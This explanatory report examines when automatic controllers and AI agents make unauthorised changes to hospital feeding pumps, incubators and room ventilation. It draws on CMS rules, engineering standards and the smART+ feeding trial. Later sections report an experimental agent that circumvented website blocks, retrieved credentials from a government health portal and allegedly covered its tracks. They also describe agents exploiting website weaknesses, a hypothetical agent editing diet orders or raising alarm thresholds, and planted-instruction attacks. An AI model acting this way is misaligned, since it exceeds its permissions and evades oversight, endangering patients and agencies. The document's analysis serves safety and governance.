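# Unauthorised actions by autonomous AI controllers in clinical settings

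## Automatic controllers and hospital orders

An automatic controller is software that reads measurements and changes a device's settings to reach a target. Hospitals use controllers in infusion pumps, ventilators, incubators, and heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems, and many of them act without anyone approving each change. A change is unauthorised when nobody with the authority to do so ordered it or allowed it in advance, or when it falls outside the limits or conditions of what was allowed. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but AI agents widen it. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that is given a goal, then chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools. There are few reports of agents changing a patient's feed or room conditions without being told to, and most of the evidence comes from simpler controllers and from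 comparable systems elsewhere.

### The closed loop

A room thermostat shows how most controllers work. Someone turns the dial to 21 °C, which is the setpoint, the value the controller is meant to hold. The thermostat measures the air at 19 °C, subtracts this from the setpoint to get an error of two degrees, and switches the heating on. It keeps measuring, and switches the heating off once the reading passes 21 °C. The room then cools and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the thermostat's actions affect its next measurement. A heater on a timer has no such loop, because it runs for an hour at six every morning whatever the room's temperature.

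Medical control loops have the same parts. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) reviews systems that manage patients' intravenous fluids. In these systems, the sensor may be a blood pressure monitor, the controller calculates how far the reading is from the target, and an infusion pump delivers the fluid.

Switching fully on and fully off is crude, and many controllers use a graded rule instead. *Design and Implementation of a Cascade Control System for a Variable Air Volume* (2025), an account of the air controls at a Baghdad hospital, relies on the proportional–integral rule:

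u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫ e(t) dt

Here e is the error, u is the output (how far to open a valve or damper), and Kp and Ki are numbers an engineer tunes. Suppose Kp is set so that a heating valve opens 10 per cent for each degree of error, and on a cold day the valve must be 20 per cent open to keep the room from cooling. With the first term alone, the room would settle two degrees too cold, because it takes a two-degree error to hold the valve at 20 per cent. The second term adds up the error over time, so it opens the valve further until the error is gone.

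All of this depends on the sensor. A thermostat on a sunny wall may read 24 °C in a cold room and keep the heating off, even though its arithmetic is correct. Avital and colleagues report that a US Food and Drug Administration workshop listed unreliable sensors among its concerns about closed loops in patient care, along with complacency and fading skills among the staff who work with them.

### Fixed rules, learned policies and AI agents

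Controllers differ in how much a person settles before the software starts to run.

In a controller with fixed rules, an engineer writes every step from measurement to action, which may take the form of if–then statements, the equation above, or a model of how the body handles fluid. A clinician or engineer also chooses the setpoint and usually an upper and a lower limit. The software only does the calculation, and anyone who has the rule, the settings and the readings can work out what the device will do next. Adaptive controllers fit this description less exactly because they change their response according to how the patient reacted to earlier doses, but an engineer has written the rule for that too.

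A learned policy is a rule that software derives from data. Its developers choose which measurements it receives, which actions it can take, which patient records or simulator to train it on, and how to score the results, such as by how many hours a patient spends within a target range. Training then adjusts a large set of numbers until the score is high. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and a nurse who wants to know why a pump slowed down may find no readable reason in those numbers. The developers can still test the policy, freeze it before use so that it stops learning, and set limits on its output.

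People choose an AI agent's goal, tools and permissions, and the agent works out the steps. Suppose an agent is given the goal of cutting a ward's overnight energy use and has access to the building management system, the software that runs a building's heating, cooling and ventilation. It might lower a setpoint, rewrite a timetable, or disable an alarm that kept reversing its changes. A thermostat can only work toward the setpoint it has. A hospital can list in advance everything a fixed-rule controller can change, and normally everything a learned policy can change. An agent's possible actions are limited only by its tools and permissions, and if the tools are general, no one may be able to list them all.

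A well-developed closed-loop system can leave the choice of target entirely to a clinician. Avital and colleagues used a four-level scale: manual control, a target set by the clinician, a target set by the system, and full automation, in which the system also selects the therapy and starts or stops it. None of the ten systems they found went beyond the second level. Their search covered only fluids and ended in January 2022, so the finding does not establish what feeding systems or AI agents do now.

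The same review separates systems that advise, systems that wait for a clinician's approval, and systems that act directly. The algorithm can be nearly the same in all three. A manufacturer can make an approval system fully automatic by removing the approval step, and can do the same to an advisory system by connecting it to a sensor and a pump. Whether a person agreed to a given change therefore depends heavily on wiring and configuration, and cannot be determined from the algorithm alone.

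### What the settings do to patients

Enteral nutrition is liquid feed given through a tube into the stomach or small bowel. It suits patients whose gut works but who cannot eat or swallow enough. A pump often controls the rate. For example, 1,500 mL a day, run continuously, is 62.5 mL an hour. Too high a rate can cause vomiting, and some of the feed may end up in the lungs, while too low a rate leaves the patient underfed.

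Parenteral nutrition delivers a mixture of glucose, amino acids, fats and salts into a vein, usually because the patient's gut cannot absorb food or has to rest. The line can carry infection into the blood, and a wrong rate or mixture directly affects blood sugar and salt levels, without digestion to slow the effect.

Premature babies and patients under anaesthesia lose heat easily, so a room that feels pleasant to staff may be too cold for them. Very dry air irritates the airways and lets static charge build up, while damp air encourages mould. Airflow dilutes and removes whatever is floating in the room. Air leaks around a door from higher pressure to lower, so an operating room needs higher pressure than the corridor to keep germs away from the open wound, and a room for a patient with tuberculosis needs lower pressure to keep the patient's germs inside. These differences are only a few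 pascals, so people in the room are unlikely to notice if one reverses.

### Orders and standing orders

Hospitals direct most of a patient's care through orders, which are recorded instructions from someone entitled to give them. The hospital approves a standing order in advance to let others act when stated conditions are met. For example, a standing order might allow a nurse to increase a patient's feeding rate by 20 mL an hour every four hours for as long as the patient tolerates it.

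In the United States, the main federal rules come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme. Hospitals must meet its conditions of participation to take part in Medicare. The condition on medical records, 42 CFR 482.24 (CMS, 2020), requires the ordering practitioner to date, time and authenticate every order promptly, including spoken orders. Another practitioner responsible for the patient may do so instead if state law and the hospital's own rules permit it. A February 2026 copy of CMS's *Condition of participation* rules has the same wording for this condition and for those on diets and buildings.

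CMS adds four requirements for standing orders and protocols. The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must review and approve them. The orders and protocols must be consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. The same people must review them regularly to check that they are still useful and safe. A practitioner must promptly date, time and authenticate each order in the patient's record. CMS introduced the joint approval requirement in a 2012 rule (Federal Register, 2012), in which it presented standing orders as a way to give hospitals flexibility.

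A standing order covers a whole class of patients once the hospital approves it, but because of the record requirement, each use produces an entry in one patient's record, authenticated by a practitioner. Staff need authority before they act, though the entry may come afterwards. In a letter that predates the 2012 rule, CMS told its surveyors that the timing of the paperwork should not delay an emergency response, although the order still had to be entered in the patient's record. Section 482.24 covers electronic systems that send notices when a patient is admitted, discharged or transferred, but it does not address software that changes a patient's treatment by itself.

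Under CMS's *Condition of participation* (2020) for food and dietetic services, 42 CFR 482.28, "all patient diets, including therapeutic diets, must be ordered" by a practitioner responsible for the patient's care, or by a qualified dietitian or nutrition professional whom the medical staff have authorised and whom state law allows to do so. Until 2014, CMS allowed only the responsible practitioner, generally a physician, to order therapeutic diets, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at HortySpringer. In March 2026, CMS's *Hospital Nutrition Service Obligations in Light of Updated Federal Nutrition Guidelines* (2026) reminded hospitals that diets must meet each patient's needs under a qualified dietitian's oversight, though most of the memo concerns sugar and processed food on menus.

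The diet rule does not name tube or intravenous feeding, but on an ordinary reading "all patient diets" includes a tube feed. Intravenous (parenteral) nutrition, which American pharmacies handle as a drug, also comes under the nursing condition, 42 CFR 482.23, where CMS requires staff to give drugs according to the orders of the practitioner responsible for the patient. The hospital therefore needs an order for the individual patient for either kind of feeding.

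### Standards for rooms

CMS's *Condition of participation* (2020) for the physical environment, 42 CFR 482.41, requires a hospital to build, arrange and maintain its premises for the safety of patients. The hospital must follow the 2012 edition of the National Fire Protection Association's Health Care Facilities Code and must have "proper ventilation, light, and temperature controls" in pharmacies, kitchens and "other appropriate areas". The section requires no practitioner's order for any of this and no entry in a patient's record. It does not explicitly exempt room air either, so the conclusion that a room's air needs no patient order is an inference from silence, though a strong one because the diet rule is so explicit. A practitioner can change a patient's diet with a new order, but a waiver of a Facilities Code provision comes from CMS, which may grant it only if it does not harm patients'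 health and safety.

Engineering standards and state rules set the actual numbers for each type of room. The Texas Administrative Code's *Ventilation Requirements for Hospitals and Outpatient Facilities*, in a 2024 copy, requires at least 20 air changes an hour in an ordinary operating room, four of them with outdoor air. At that rate, a volume of air equal to the whole room passes through every three minutes. Humidity must be between 30 and 60 per cent and the design temperature between 68 and 73 °F (20 to 23 °C), and air must flow outwards to neighbouring areas. For surgery on patients with airborne infections, the code instead requires air to flow inwards and the hospital to exhaust all of it outdoors. Engineers design the plant to meet such figures and enter the setpoints in the building management system. Facilities staff then monitor the readings and respond to alarms.

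The Korean Iraqi Critical Care Hospital in Baghdad follows much the same pattern as in the United States. *Design and Implementation of a Cascade Control System* describes two operating rooms there. The designers worked to 18–22 °C and 40–60 per cent humidity, limits that they attribute to Standard 170-2017 of ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers. Surgical staff set the temperature on a seven-inch touch screen in the room, and operators at a central computer can adjust the plant remotely. As the engineers describe it, neither step involves an order for the patient. The paper covers only air, so the comparison does not extend to Iraqi practice on diets.

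The Baghdad design also shows that software following fixed rules can produce settings that no person entered. It has two nested loops. The outer loop compares the temperature staff have entered with the room's reading and continually calculates a target for the inner loop, which moves the dampers and keeps the pressure above that of the corridor. One air-handling unit serves both rooms, and each room has its own supply and return dampers so that it can hold its own conditions. When dampers close in one room, the pressure in the shared duct rises and the fan slows. The engineers report that the rooms stayed within 18–22 °C and 3–15 pascals in tests that included opened doors.

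A change to a feed can be checked against an order that identifies the patient, the person who gave it and the time. A change to a room's air is usually compared with a range for that type of room, regardless of who is in it, and may affect several patients without appearing in their records. Some cases are less clear-cut. A doctor may order isolation for a patient with tuberculosis, which puts the patient in a room with inward airflow, but facilities staff maintain that airflow. The air temperature in an incubator is part of one baby's treatment, so it is more like a feed than like the air in the ward.

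## What makes an automatic change unauthorised

### Four conditions

An automatic change to a patient's feed or room is authorised when it meets four conditions:

1. Someone entitled to decide the setting gave permission.
2. The permission covers this kind of change.
3. The change stays within the stated limits.
4. The circumstances on which the permission depends still hold when the change happens.

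A change that fails any one of these is unauthorised.

Who is entitled to make a change depends on what is being changed. Under the CMS rules, a dietitian whom the medical staff have authorised can order a tube feed. That authorisation does not let her change the air pressure in an operating room, and the engineer who sets the pressure cannot order a feed. A manufacturer whose software update raises a pump's default rate is not entitled to choose any patient's rate.

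The kind of change matters because people usually give permission with a particular action in mind. A facilities manager who lets software lower temperatures at night has not agreed to let it switch off alarms, even if that would save more energy. Who or what makes the change can also matter. A standing order that lets nurses raise a feed by 20 mL an hour relies on a nurse looking at the patient first, so a pump that makes the same increase by itself needs separate permission.

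The software may make a kind of change only if someone has expressly permitted it, and it can breach a restriction only if that restriction is written down. The definition therefore depends on the hospital's orders and protocols, and on any device instructions it has adopted. A hospital that writes few restrictions will record few unauthorised changes, however much harm its equipment does. This is a weakness, but two people with the same documents and facts should usually agree on whether a change was unauthorised.

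### A feed that catches up

Suppose a patient is due 1,500 mL of feed a day, starting at midnight at 62.5 mL an hour. At eight in the morning, when the patient has received 500 mL, staff stop the pump for four hours for a scan. At noon, 1,000 mL remain to be delivered in twelve hours. A pump that adjusts its rate to deliver the full daily volume, as some feeding systems do, then raises the rate to 83 mL an hour.

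The pump's rate increase is authorised if the dietitian ordered 1,500 mL a day and allowed the pump to catch up at no more than 90 mL an hour. If she ordered 62.5 mL an hour, the increase is unauthorised, even though the day's total is correct.

An order that gives only the daily volume is harder to judge. It is safer to read it as permitting catch-up only if the hospital's protocol does so and sets a ceiling. If the order allowed any rate that would deliver the volume, the pump could run at 167 mL an hour for the last six hours of the day after a ten-hour pause, and it is hard to believe that the dietitian meant to allow this. With a ceiling of 90 mL an hour, the pump could make up for a pause of just under five hours, but after a ten-hour pause it would have to end the day 460 mL short.

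Whether a change is authorised also depends on why the feed was paused. If a nurse stopped it because the patient was vomiting, a permission that depends on the patient tolerating the feed no longer applies, and even a rate of 83 mL an hour is unauthorised. A pump that records only that it stopped has no data to distinguish a pause for vomiting from a pause for a scan.

### An incubator with a loose probe

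A clinician sets an incubator to keep a baby's skin at 36.5 °C. The controller warms the air according to a probe on the baby's skin. The probe comes off and starts measuring the air, which is at 33 °C, so the controller calculates an error of 3.5 degrees and turns up the heat.

An authorised clinician chose the setpoint and allowed the controller to heat the air, and the heater may stay within its permitted range throughout. The change is still unauthorised if the probe is not measuring the baby, because the clinician's permission depended on that measurement. Checking the heater's output against its limits would not reveal the problem.

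### An operating room that seems empty

Suppose a hospital lets its building management system cut the airflow in an operating room from 20 air changes an hour to 6 when the room is empty. A surgical team stands almost still over a patient for half an hour. The motion sensor detects no movement, so the system reduces the airflow, and a full change of air now takes ten minutes instead of three. The sensor works as its maker intended, but the software treats a lack of movement as proof that the room is empty.

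The change is unauthorised if the hospital approved the reduction "when the room is empty", but authorised if it approved the reduction "after thirty minutes without movement". An engineer has to translate the first wording into something like the second before software can use it, and the two conditions can give different results without anyone noticing. Whether the change is authorised depends on the version that the entitled person approved, whatever the code contains.

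In Texas, even the second wording would not be enough. The state's minimum is 20, so a facilities manager is not entitled to allow 6 during an operation.

### An agent that edits a diet order

A ward manager gives an AI agent access to patients' electronic records and tells it to "improve nutrition". The agent finds a patient who is losing weight and changes the diet order from 1,500 to 1,800 mL a day. The manager is neither a practitioner responsible for the patient nor an authorised dietitian, so under the CMS rules she could not have ordered the change herself or authorised the agent to order it.

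Now suppose that the patient's dietitian gave the instruction. She is entitled to change the order, but the agent's edit is still unauthorised because she named only a result. She did not say that the agent could edit orders, and she set no limits. The edit would have been authorised if she had approved the agent's draft before it took effect, or if a valid protocol had let the agent adjust the volume by up to 20 per cent for patients like this one.

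The pump now runs to an order for 1,800 mL, so a nurse who compares the two will find that they match. The higher rate is still unauthorised because no entitled person agreed to the new order. An agent that can edit orders can therefore alter the record that staff use to check whether a change was allowed.

### Whether every sensor fault counts

One objection to the incubator case is that if a loose probe makes the heating unauthorised, then any action caused by a sensor fault seems to be unauthorised too. The term suggests disobedience, but it would also apply when the cause is a worn-out cable.

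The definition classifies changes without assigning blame. A bank that pays out on a well-forged cheque has made a payment its customer did not authorise, even if the clerk checked the signature carefully. Similarly, the incubator's heating can be unauthorised even if no person or system was at fault.

Many sensor faults also fall outside the definition. Suppose the probe reads 0.2 °C low, within the 0.3 °C error that the incubator's specification allows. The heater runs slightly more than it should, but the clinician accepted that much error by using the device. If a probe fails completely and the controller switches to a fallback state that the hospital has approved, that change is authorised. If only the display goes dark, no setting has changed. A fault makes a change unauthorised when it causes the change and permission for the change depended on the fault being absent.

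The objection is partly right. A probe could drift by a degree without any outward sign, and the heating would be unauthorised even though nobody at the bedside could have known. Staff may find out only after checking the baby with a second thermometer. The alternative is to judge each change by the readings the controller had at the time. By that standard, the heating with a loose probe and the reduced airflow over a surgical team would both be authorised, and a hospital looking for unauthorised changes would miss two of the most dangerous kinds.

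### Malfunctions, harmful orders, unapproved software and intruders

A malfunction is a failure to work as designed. A pump that runs at full speed because of a stuck relay has malfunctioned and made an unauthorised change. The operating room's airflow fell without any malfunction.

An authorised change can still injure a patient. Suppose an order lets a feeding pump raise its rate by 20 mL an hour every four hours while the patient shows no sign of intolerance, but sets no maximum. A feed that starts at 40 mL an hour could reach 160 mL an hour within a day. Each increase follows the order, but the resulting rate may be far too high. The order needs correcting, and searching for a device acting outside its orders would waste time.

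People can also install software without approval. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, in which 72 per cent said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells digital security products, and the figure does not show how many of those tools can alter treatment. An unapproved tool may never change a device's settings. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which a meeting agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This was a serious disclosure, but it did not change any patient's care.

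Approving a tool is therefore separate from authorising a change. If a doctor uses unapproved software to enter a feeding rate she chose herself, she breaks the hospital's rules, but the rate is authorised. An approved controller can also make an unauthorised change, as the incubator did.

A change is clearly unauthorised when an outsider breaks into a pump and alters its rate. The category is less clear with AI agents, because an outsider can steer an agent without breaking into the device it controls. Security experts told Bettelheim that an attacker could take over an agent working under a physician's supervision by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The record might then show only that the agent's account made the change, whether an intruder caused it or the agent chose it. The hospital would need to know which happened, because it would have to shut out an intruder but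 narrow the permissions of an agent that went too far on its own.

### How a broad goal leads to steps nobody asked for

An agent tries a step, looks at what happened and chooses the next. Its goal specifies the result but leaves the agent to choose most of the steps. If the agent can choose among ten actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and nobody will have reviewed them all.

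Suppose the agent told to "improve nutrition" measures its success by how much of each patient's target volume the pump delivers. It finds that an alarm keeps stopping one patient's feed. It could message the dietitian and wait until morning, raise the alarm's threshold, or edit the order to a higher hourly rate so that the pump delivers more between stops. By that measure, waiting looks like the worst choice. The agent can choose either of the other two without hostile intent or a calculation error.

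When a system denies access, a person usually understands that someone has forbidden the action, but an agent may treat the denial as another failed attempt and try a different route. It may do this unless its developers have trained it to stop or limited its access so that no other route exists.

An agent is more likely to make an unauthorised change when both its goal and its access are broad. An agent told to set one pump to 70 mL an hour has little reason to use the hospital's other systems, even if it can reach them. An agent with a vague goal and read-only access to records can draft poor advice but cannot change an order.

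AI agents have behaved in this way on the open internet. According to the Dutch outlet ICT&health, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, analysed agents' activity between March and September 2026. The agents had not received cybersecurity tasks, but when ordinary ways of collecting information failed, they tried techniques such as exploiting weaknesses in websites. Transluce found no evidence that the attempts it identified against public data sources had succeeded, though it stressed that its data were incomplete.

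In one trace from 18 July, a program running in a browser tried to submit a query to a public statistics service of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and accepted the service's data-use terms in the process. The query failed a second later. Transluce could not reconstruct the whole sequence, and found no case in its data of agents obtaining non-public information from the service. Accepting terms is a small step, but an agent can take it on someone's behalf without being asked.

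### The Medicare statistics portal

In a better-documented case, an agent did get past the limits. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI uses such questions to train its models to find and interpret public information. The models were supposed to answer them from published statistics, according to the company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

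Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia where researchers look up totals for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site's blocks were in effect telling the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around them.

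The agent found a weakness that gave it access to non-public parts of the service. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, according to an OpenAI statement reported by IT-Online. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records. Australian officials said the portal held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle claims and personal information, Anews reported. That separation is stronger evidence that individual records were not reached than OpenAI's review alone, because OpenAI's accounts have been inconsistent. OpenAI first told Services Australia, in a September email, that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, according to Information Age, but later stated publicly that the agent had retrieved credentials.

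Bettelheim also reports a claim from the Cloud Security Alliance that the agent appeared to try to cover its tracks. Because the claim comes from an industry body, it carries less weight than what OpenAI has admitted about its own model.

OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to". The access was also unauthorised under the four conditions. OpenAI could decide what its model should research, but only Services Australia was entitled to grant access to its non-public files. The task covered reading published figures, not running commands on a government server or writing files there. The access would still have been unauthorised if the files had contained exactly the figure the agent was looking for.

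The model's activity at the Victorian Department of Health is harder to classify. Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals and details of how the reporting system was set up. According to IT-Online, OpenAI said it was unclear how far this information was meant to be accessible, since that depended on the responsible Victorian agency's policies. Information Age reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had earlier described the agents' contact with this department and two other bodies as "entirely normal". OpenAI's later account does not fit that description well. Its agents had also tried and failed to bypass access controls at one of those bodies, the Institute of Health and Welfare.

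The case supports the explanation of how a broad goal can lead an agent past a limit, because a routine research question was enough to start the sequence. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a hospital, because the model was experimental, lacked the usual safeguards and was working through public websites. The model did not alter anyone's treatment, and the portal did not control any medical device.

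### No documented case at the bedside

Searches have found no documented case of an AI agent changing a patient's feed or room conditions without being told to. Bettelheim mentions changes to doctors' orders, but only as something that could happen if hospitals gave agents broad access to their records.

One possible explanation is that few agents can do it yet. In the Imprivata survey, 28 per cent of health organisations had agentic AI in production and another 44 per cent were piloting or testing new uses. These figures cover agentic AI in general, and an agent that schedules appointments cannot change a feeding rate unless someone also connects it to orders or pumps.

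Under-reporting is also a problem. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and notified Services Australia about three months after it happened. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

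A hospital could miss a change for more ordinary reasons. A feeding rate of 70 mL an hour looks as plausible as 60, and a nurse who notices the error may correct it and report it as a pump fault or a colleague's mistake. If an agent works through a clinician's login, its change may appear in the record as the clinician's. A brief drop in airflow may not appear in any patient's record.

Someone who does recognise such an event may have no duty to make it public. In October 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the authorities about breaches by their agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. According to the same article, the United States had no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour they discovered. In November, Australia's government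 accepted recommendations that included mandatory reporting by AI companies, as described in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, but it did not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. A duty on AI companies would not necessarily apply to a hospital that had configured an agent badly.

A count of zero establishes little when reporting is poor. Suppose agents with access to feeding orders had worked for 10,000 patient-days and nobody had reported an unauthorised change. If every such change would have been reported, statisticians could say with about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 3 in 10,000 patient-days. If only one in ten would have been reported, the upper limit would rise to 30 in 10,000. For agents at the bedside, neither the number of patient-days nor the share of events that people report is known,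 so the absence of documented cases cannot yet be used to estimate risk.

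## Controllers that adjust feeding

Controllers simpler than AI agents have changed feeding rates at the bedside in at least one intensive care unit, though AI agents may not yet be doing so. The smART+ platform stops a tube feed, restarts it and raises its rate without approval for each change. TPN2.0, a system trained on patient records, suggests an intravenous formula for a premature baby, and a doctor decides whether to use it. Insulin pumps are also relevant because the insulin a patient needs depends on how much feed is arriving.

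### How the smART+ platform works

The Israeli company ART MEDICAL designed smART+ for intensive care. *Controlled enteral nutrition in critical care patients* (Kagan, Hellerman-Itzhaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a feeding pump, a control unit that runs the software, a module that measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, a collection bag that the system weighs, and a stomach tube. Sensors on the tube measure impedance, which is how strongly their surroundings resist a small electric current. Liquid carries the current more easily than air does, so a drop in impedance that moves up the tube suggests reflux, meaning that stomach contents are rising. Reflux is dangerous for a patient on a ventilator because the liquid can run into the lungs.

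The same sensors help staff to place the tube and then show whether it has slipped. If it has, the system pauses the feed, according to ART MEDICAL's *Optimizing nutrition for ICU patients* (2023). When the sensors detect what the company calls "massive" reflux, the system stops the feed, lets the stomach drain into the bag to lower the pressure, and inflates a balloon on the tube inside the gullet. The balloon, which was inflated to 30 mmHg in Kagan and colleagues' trial, keeps the liquid from reaching the throat. The weight of the bag shows how much liquid the patient has lost.

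These actions can be very frequent. ART MEDICAL's *Daily Report* (2023), a sample printout, lists 1,302 refluxes, 168 of them massive, and 86 balloon inflations of about ten seconds each, or one every 17 minutes over a full day. The manufacturer's sample may not be typical, but no nurse could approve each action at that pace. The refluxes lasted a total of 2 hours 57 minutes. If the pump had stopped for all of them, a patient fed at 62.5 mL an hour would have missed about 185 mL.

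The system later replaces some of the feed the patient missed, spreading it over the rest of the planned period, which is usually 24 hours. In the trial, it replaced 50 per cent of gut losses, such as feed that drained into the bag, and 100 per cent of procedural losses, which occur when staff stop the feed for a scan or an operation. The lower figure for gut losses is probably a precaution, since a stomach that has just rejected feed may not tolerate the full amount again.

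Staff make the larger decisions. In the trial, they inserted the tube and confirmed its position with an X-ray. Physicians planned each day's feed as a share of the patient's measured energy use, and the care team chose the product, taking account of deficits the software had calculated. Within that plan, the software controls when the feed runs, how fast it runs after a stop and when the balloon inflates.

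The energy figure behind the plan is partly an assumption. The standard calculation, the Weir formula, needs both the oxygen a patient uses (VO2) and the carbon dioxide the patient produces (VCO2), in millilitres a minute:

energy use in kcal a day = (3.9 × VO2 + 1.1 × VCO2) × 1.44

When there is no oxygen sensor, smART+ uses a fixed ratio of 0.89 mL of carbon dioxide produced for every millilitre of oxygen consumed. For a patient who breathes out 200 mL of carbon dioxide a minute, it calculates an oxygen consumption of 225 mL a minute and an energy use of 1,579 kcal a day. The true ratio depends on what the body is burning. If it is 0.80, the patient is using 250 mL of oxygen a minute and 1,721 kcal a day. The energy estimate is then 8 per cent too low, and a pump that delivers the plan exactly will reproduce the full error in the patient's feed. Kagan and colleagues report that measurements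 based on carbon dioxide alone can be wrong by up to 15 per cent.

In its brochure, ART MEDICAL describes continuous energy measurement as "driving adjustment of caloric intake", which could mean either that a physician reads the figure or that software acts on it. If software acts on it, the controller would be choosing its own target, which would make it more autonomous than any of the ten fluid systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed.

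### Catching up after a pause

In the earlier example, a feed of 1,500 mL a day runs at 62.5 mL an hour. If staff stop it for a procedure from hour 6 to hour 9, 1,125 mL remains for the last 15 hours, so the pump has to run at 75 mL an hour to deliver the full volume. Nobody specifically ordered this 20 per cent increase, and it is authorised only if the order or the protocol allows catch-up.

The size of the rise depends on when the pause comes as well as on how long it lasts. If a feed planned to last T hours stops at hour a and restarts at hour b, then

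new rate = old rate × (T − a) / (T − b)

In the example, the multiplier is 18/15, or 1.2. If the same three-hour pause fell between hours 18 and 21, the multiplier would be 6/3, and the pump would have to run at 125 mL an hour, twice the original rate. A hospital's ceiling on catch-up feeding therefore matters most late in the feeding period.

The new rate also depends on why feed was lost. Suppose that the feed never stopped, but by hour 9 the patient had brought up 187.5 mL into the bag, equal to three hours of feed at 62.5 mL an hour. Under the trial's settings, the system would replace half of it, about 94 mL, and run at roughly 69 mL an hour instead of 75. The reflux sensors therefore provide some evidence of why the patient fell behind, which an ordinary pump lacks. They would not help if a nurse paused the feed by hand because the patient felt sick and the system counted the pause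 as a procedure. The patient would then get all of the missed feed back, at the higher rate.

### The randomised trial

Between September 2019 and February 2022, Kagan and colleagues randomly assigned 100 ventilated adults at Rabin Medical Center in Israel to smART+ or to standard care with an ordinary pump. The main outcome was how much each day's feed differed from the planned volume, in either direction, averaged over days 2 to 14. They subtracted feed that had drained back out and excluded days when a doctor had stopped tube feeding.

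As a controller, smART+ worked well because it delivered close to the planned volume. The average deviation was 10.5 per cent with smART+ and 34.3 per cent with standard care. Patients on smART+ received within 10 per cent of the plan on 75.7 per cent of days, compared with 23.3 per cent for patients on standard care. Standard care delivered too much as well as too little. Thirteen of its 50 patients received more than planned, by an average of 34 per cent, while only one smART+ patient did, by less than 3 per cent.

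Whether this helped the patients is much less clear. Those on smART+ spent an average of 10.4 days in intensive care and 9.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 13.7 and 12.8 days in the other group. Nine of the 50 smART+ patients died in intensive care, compared with six of 50 in the other group. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.40), but the trial was too small to show much about deaths. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer deaths with smART+ to 20 points more. Deaths can also shorten the average stay, though Kagan and colleagues found that smART+ patients who died had stayed about as long as those who survived.

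The two groups did not differ significantly in the energy they received. On day 7, for example, the average smART+ patient received 1,154 kcal, 91 per cent of the 1,274 kcal that physicians had planned. The average patient in standard care received more, 1,321 kcal, but this was 73 per cent of a higher target, 1,813 kcal.

The targets differed partly because measured energy use differed, averaging 1,725 kcal a day in the smART+ group and 2,028 in the other. The two groups used different instruments, and nobody compared the instruments, so the difference may come from the patients, the instruments or both. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the lower target may explain the better feeding score and the shorter stays. If so, the benefit came from feeding patients less, which a physician could do with an ordinary pump.

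The trial also has more familiar limitations. It took place in one hospital, and staff knew which patients had the new device. ART MEDICAL initiated the trial, paid for it and helped to write the protocol. The trial was meant to enrol 200 patients but stopped after a scheduled analysis of the first 100, although the protocol contained no rule for stopping. Kagan and colleagues reply that the result was strong enough to satisfy any commonly used rule. That is a fair defence of the feeding result, but not of the findings on deaths and length of stay, for which another 100 patients would have helped a good deal.

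They reported no treatment-related adverse events, and the balloon caused no bleeding in the gullet. Their listed outcomes did not include how often the system paused a feed unnecessarily or raised the feeding rate when a clinician would have refused to.

US regulators have cleared only a simpler predecessor, smARTrack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in June 2015, according to the copy of the decision in Innolitics' *smARTrack Feeding Tube System* (2015). The device stops the feed when the tube moves out of position, but its stated uses do not include a balloon or catch-up feeding. Clearance meant that the agency judged it substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, and human testing was limited to ten healthy volunteers. A later version, described in ART MEDICAL's *The smART V1 System*, also stops the feed for reflux, but the company marks it as not approved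 for sale in the United States. The company's 2023 brochures for smART+ carry a similar notice.

### Whether stomach contents should stop a feed

Nurses have run the same loop by hand since long before smART+. They draw fluid back up the feeding tube with a syringe, measure it, and pause the feed if there seems to be too much. The reasoning is that a full stomach leads to vomiting, which leads to pneumonia.

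The GASTRIC-PICU trial tested this practice in 4,700 ventilated children at 23 intensive care units in the United Kingdom and one in Switzerland. *Gastric Residual Volume Assessment in Critically Ill Children* (Tume, Mouncey and colleagues) compared usual care, in which staff checked the stomach at least every six hours, with care in which they watched for clinical signs and checked only for a particular reason. Staff checked each child about 3.8 times a day in the first group and 0.5 times in the second.

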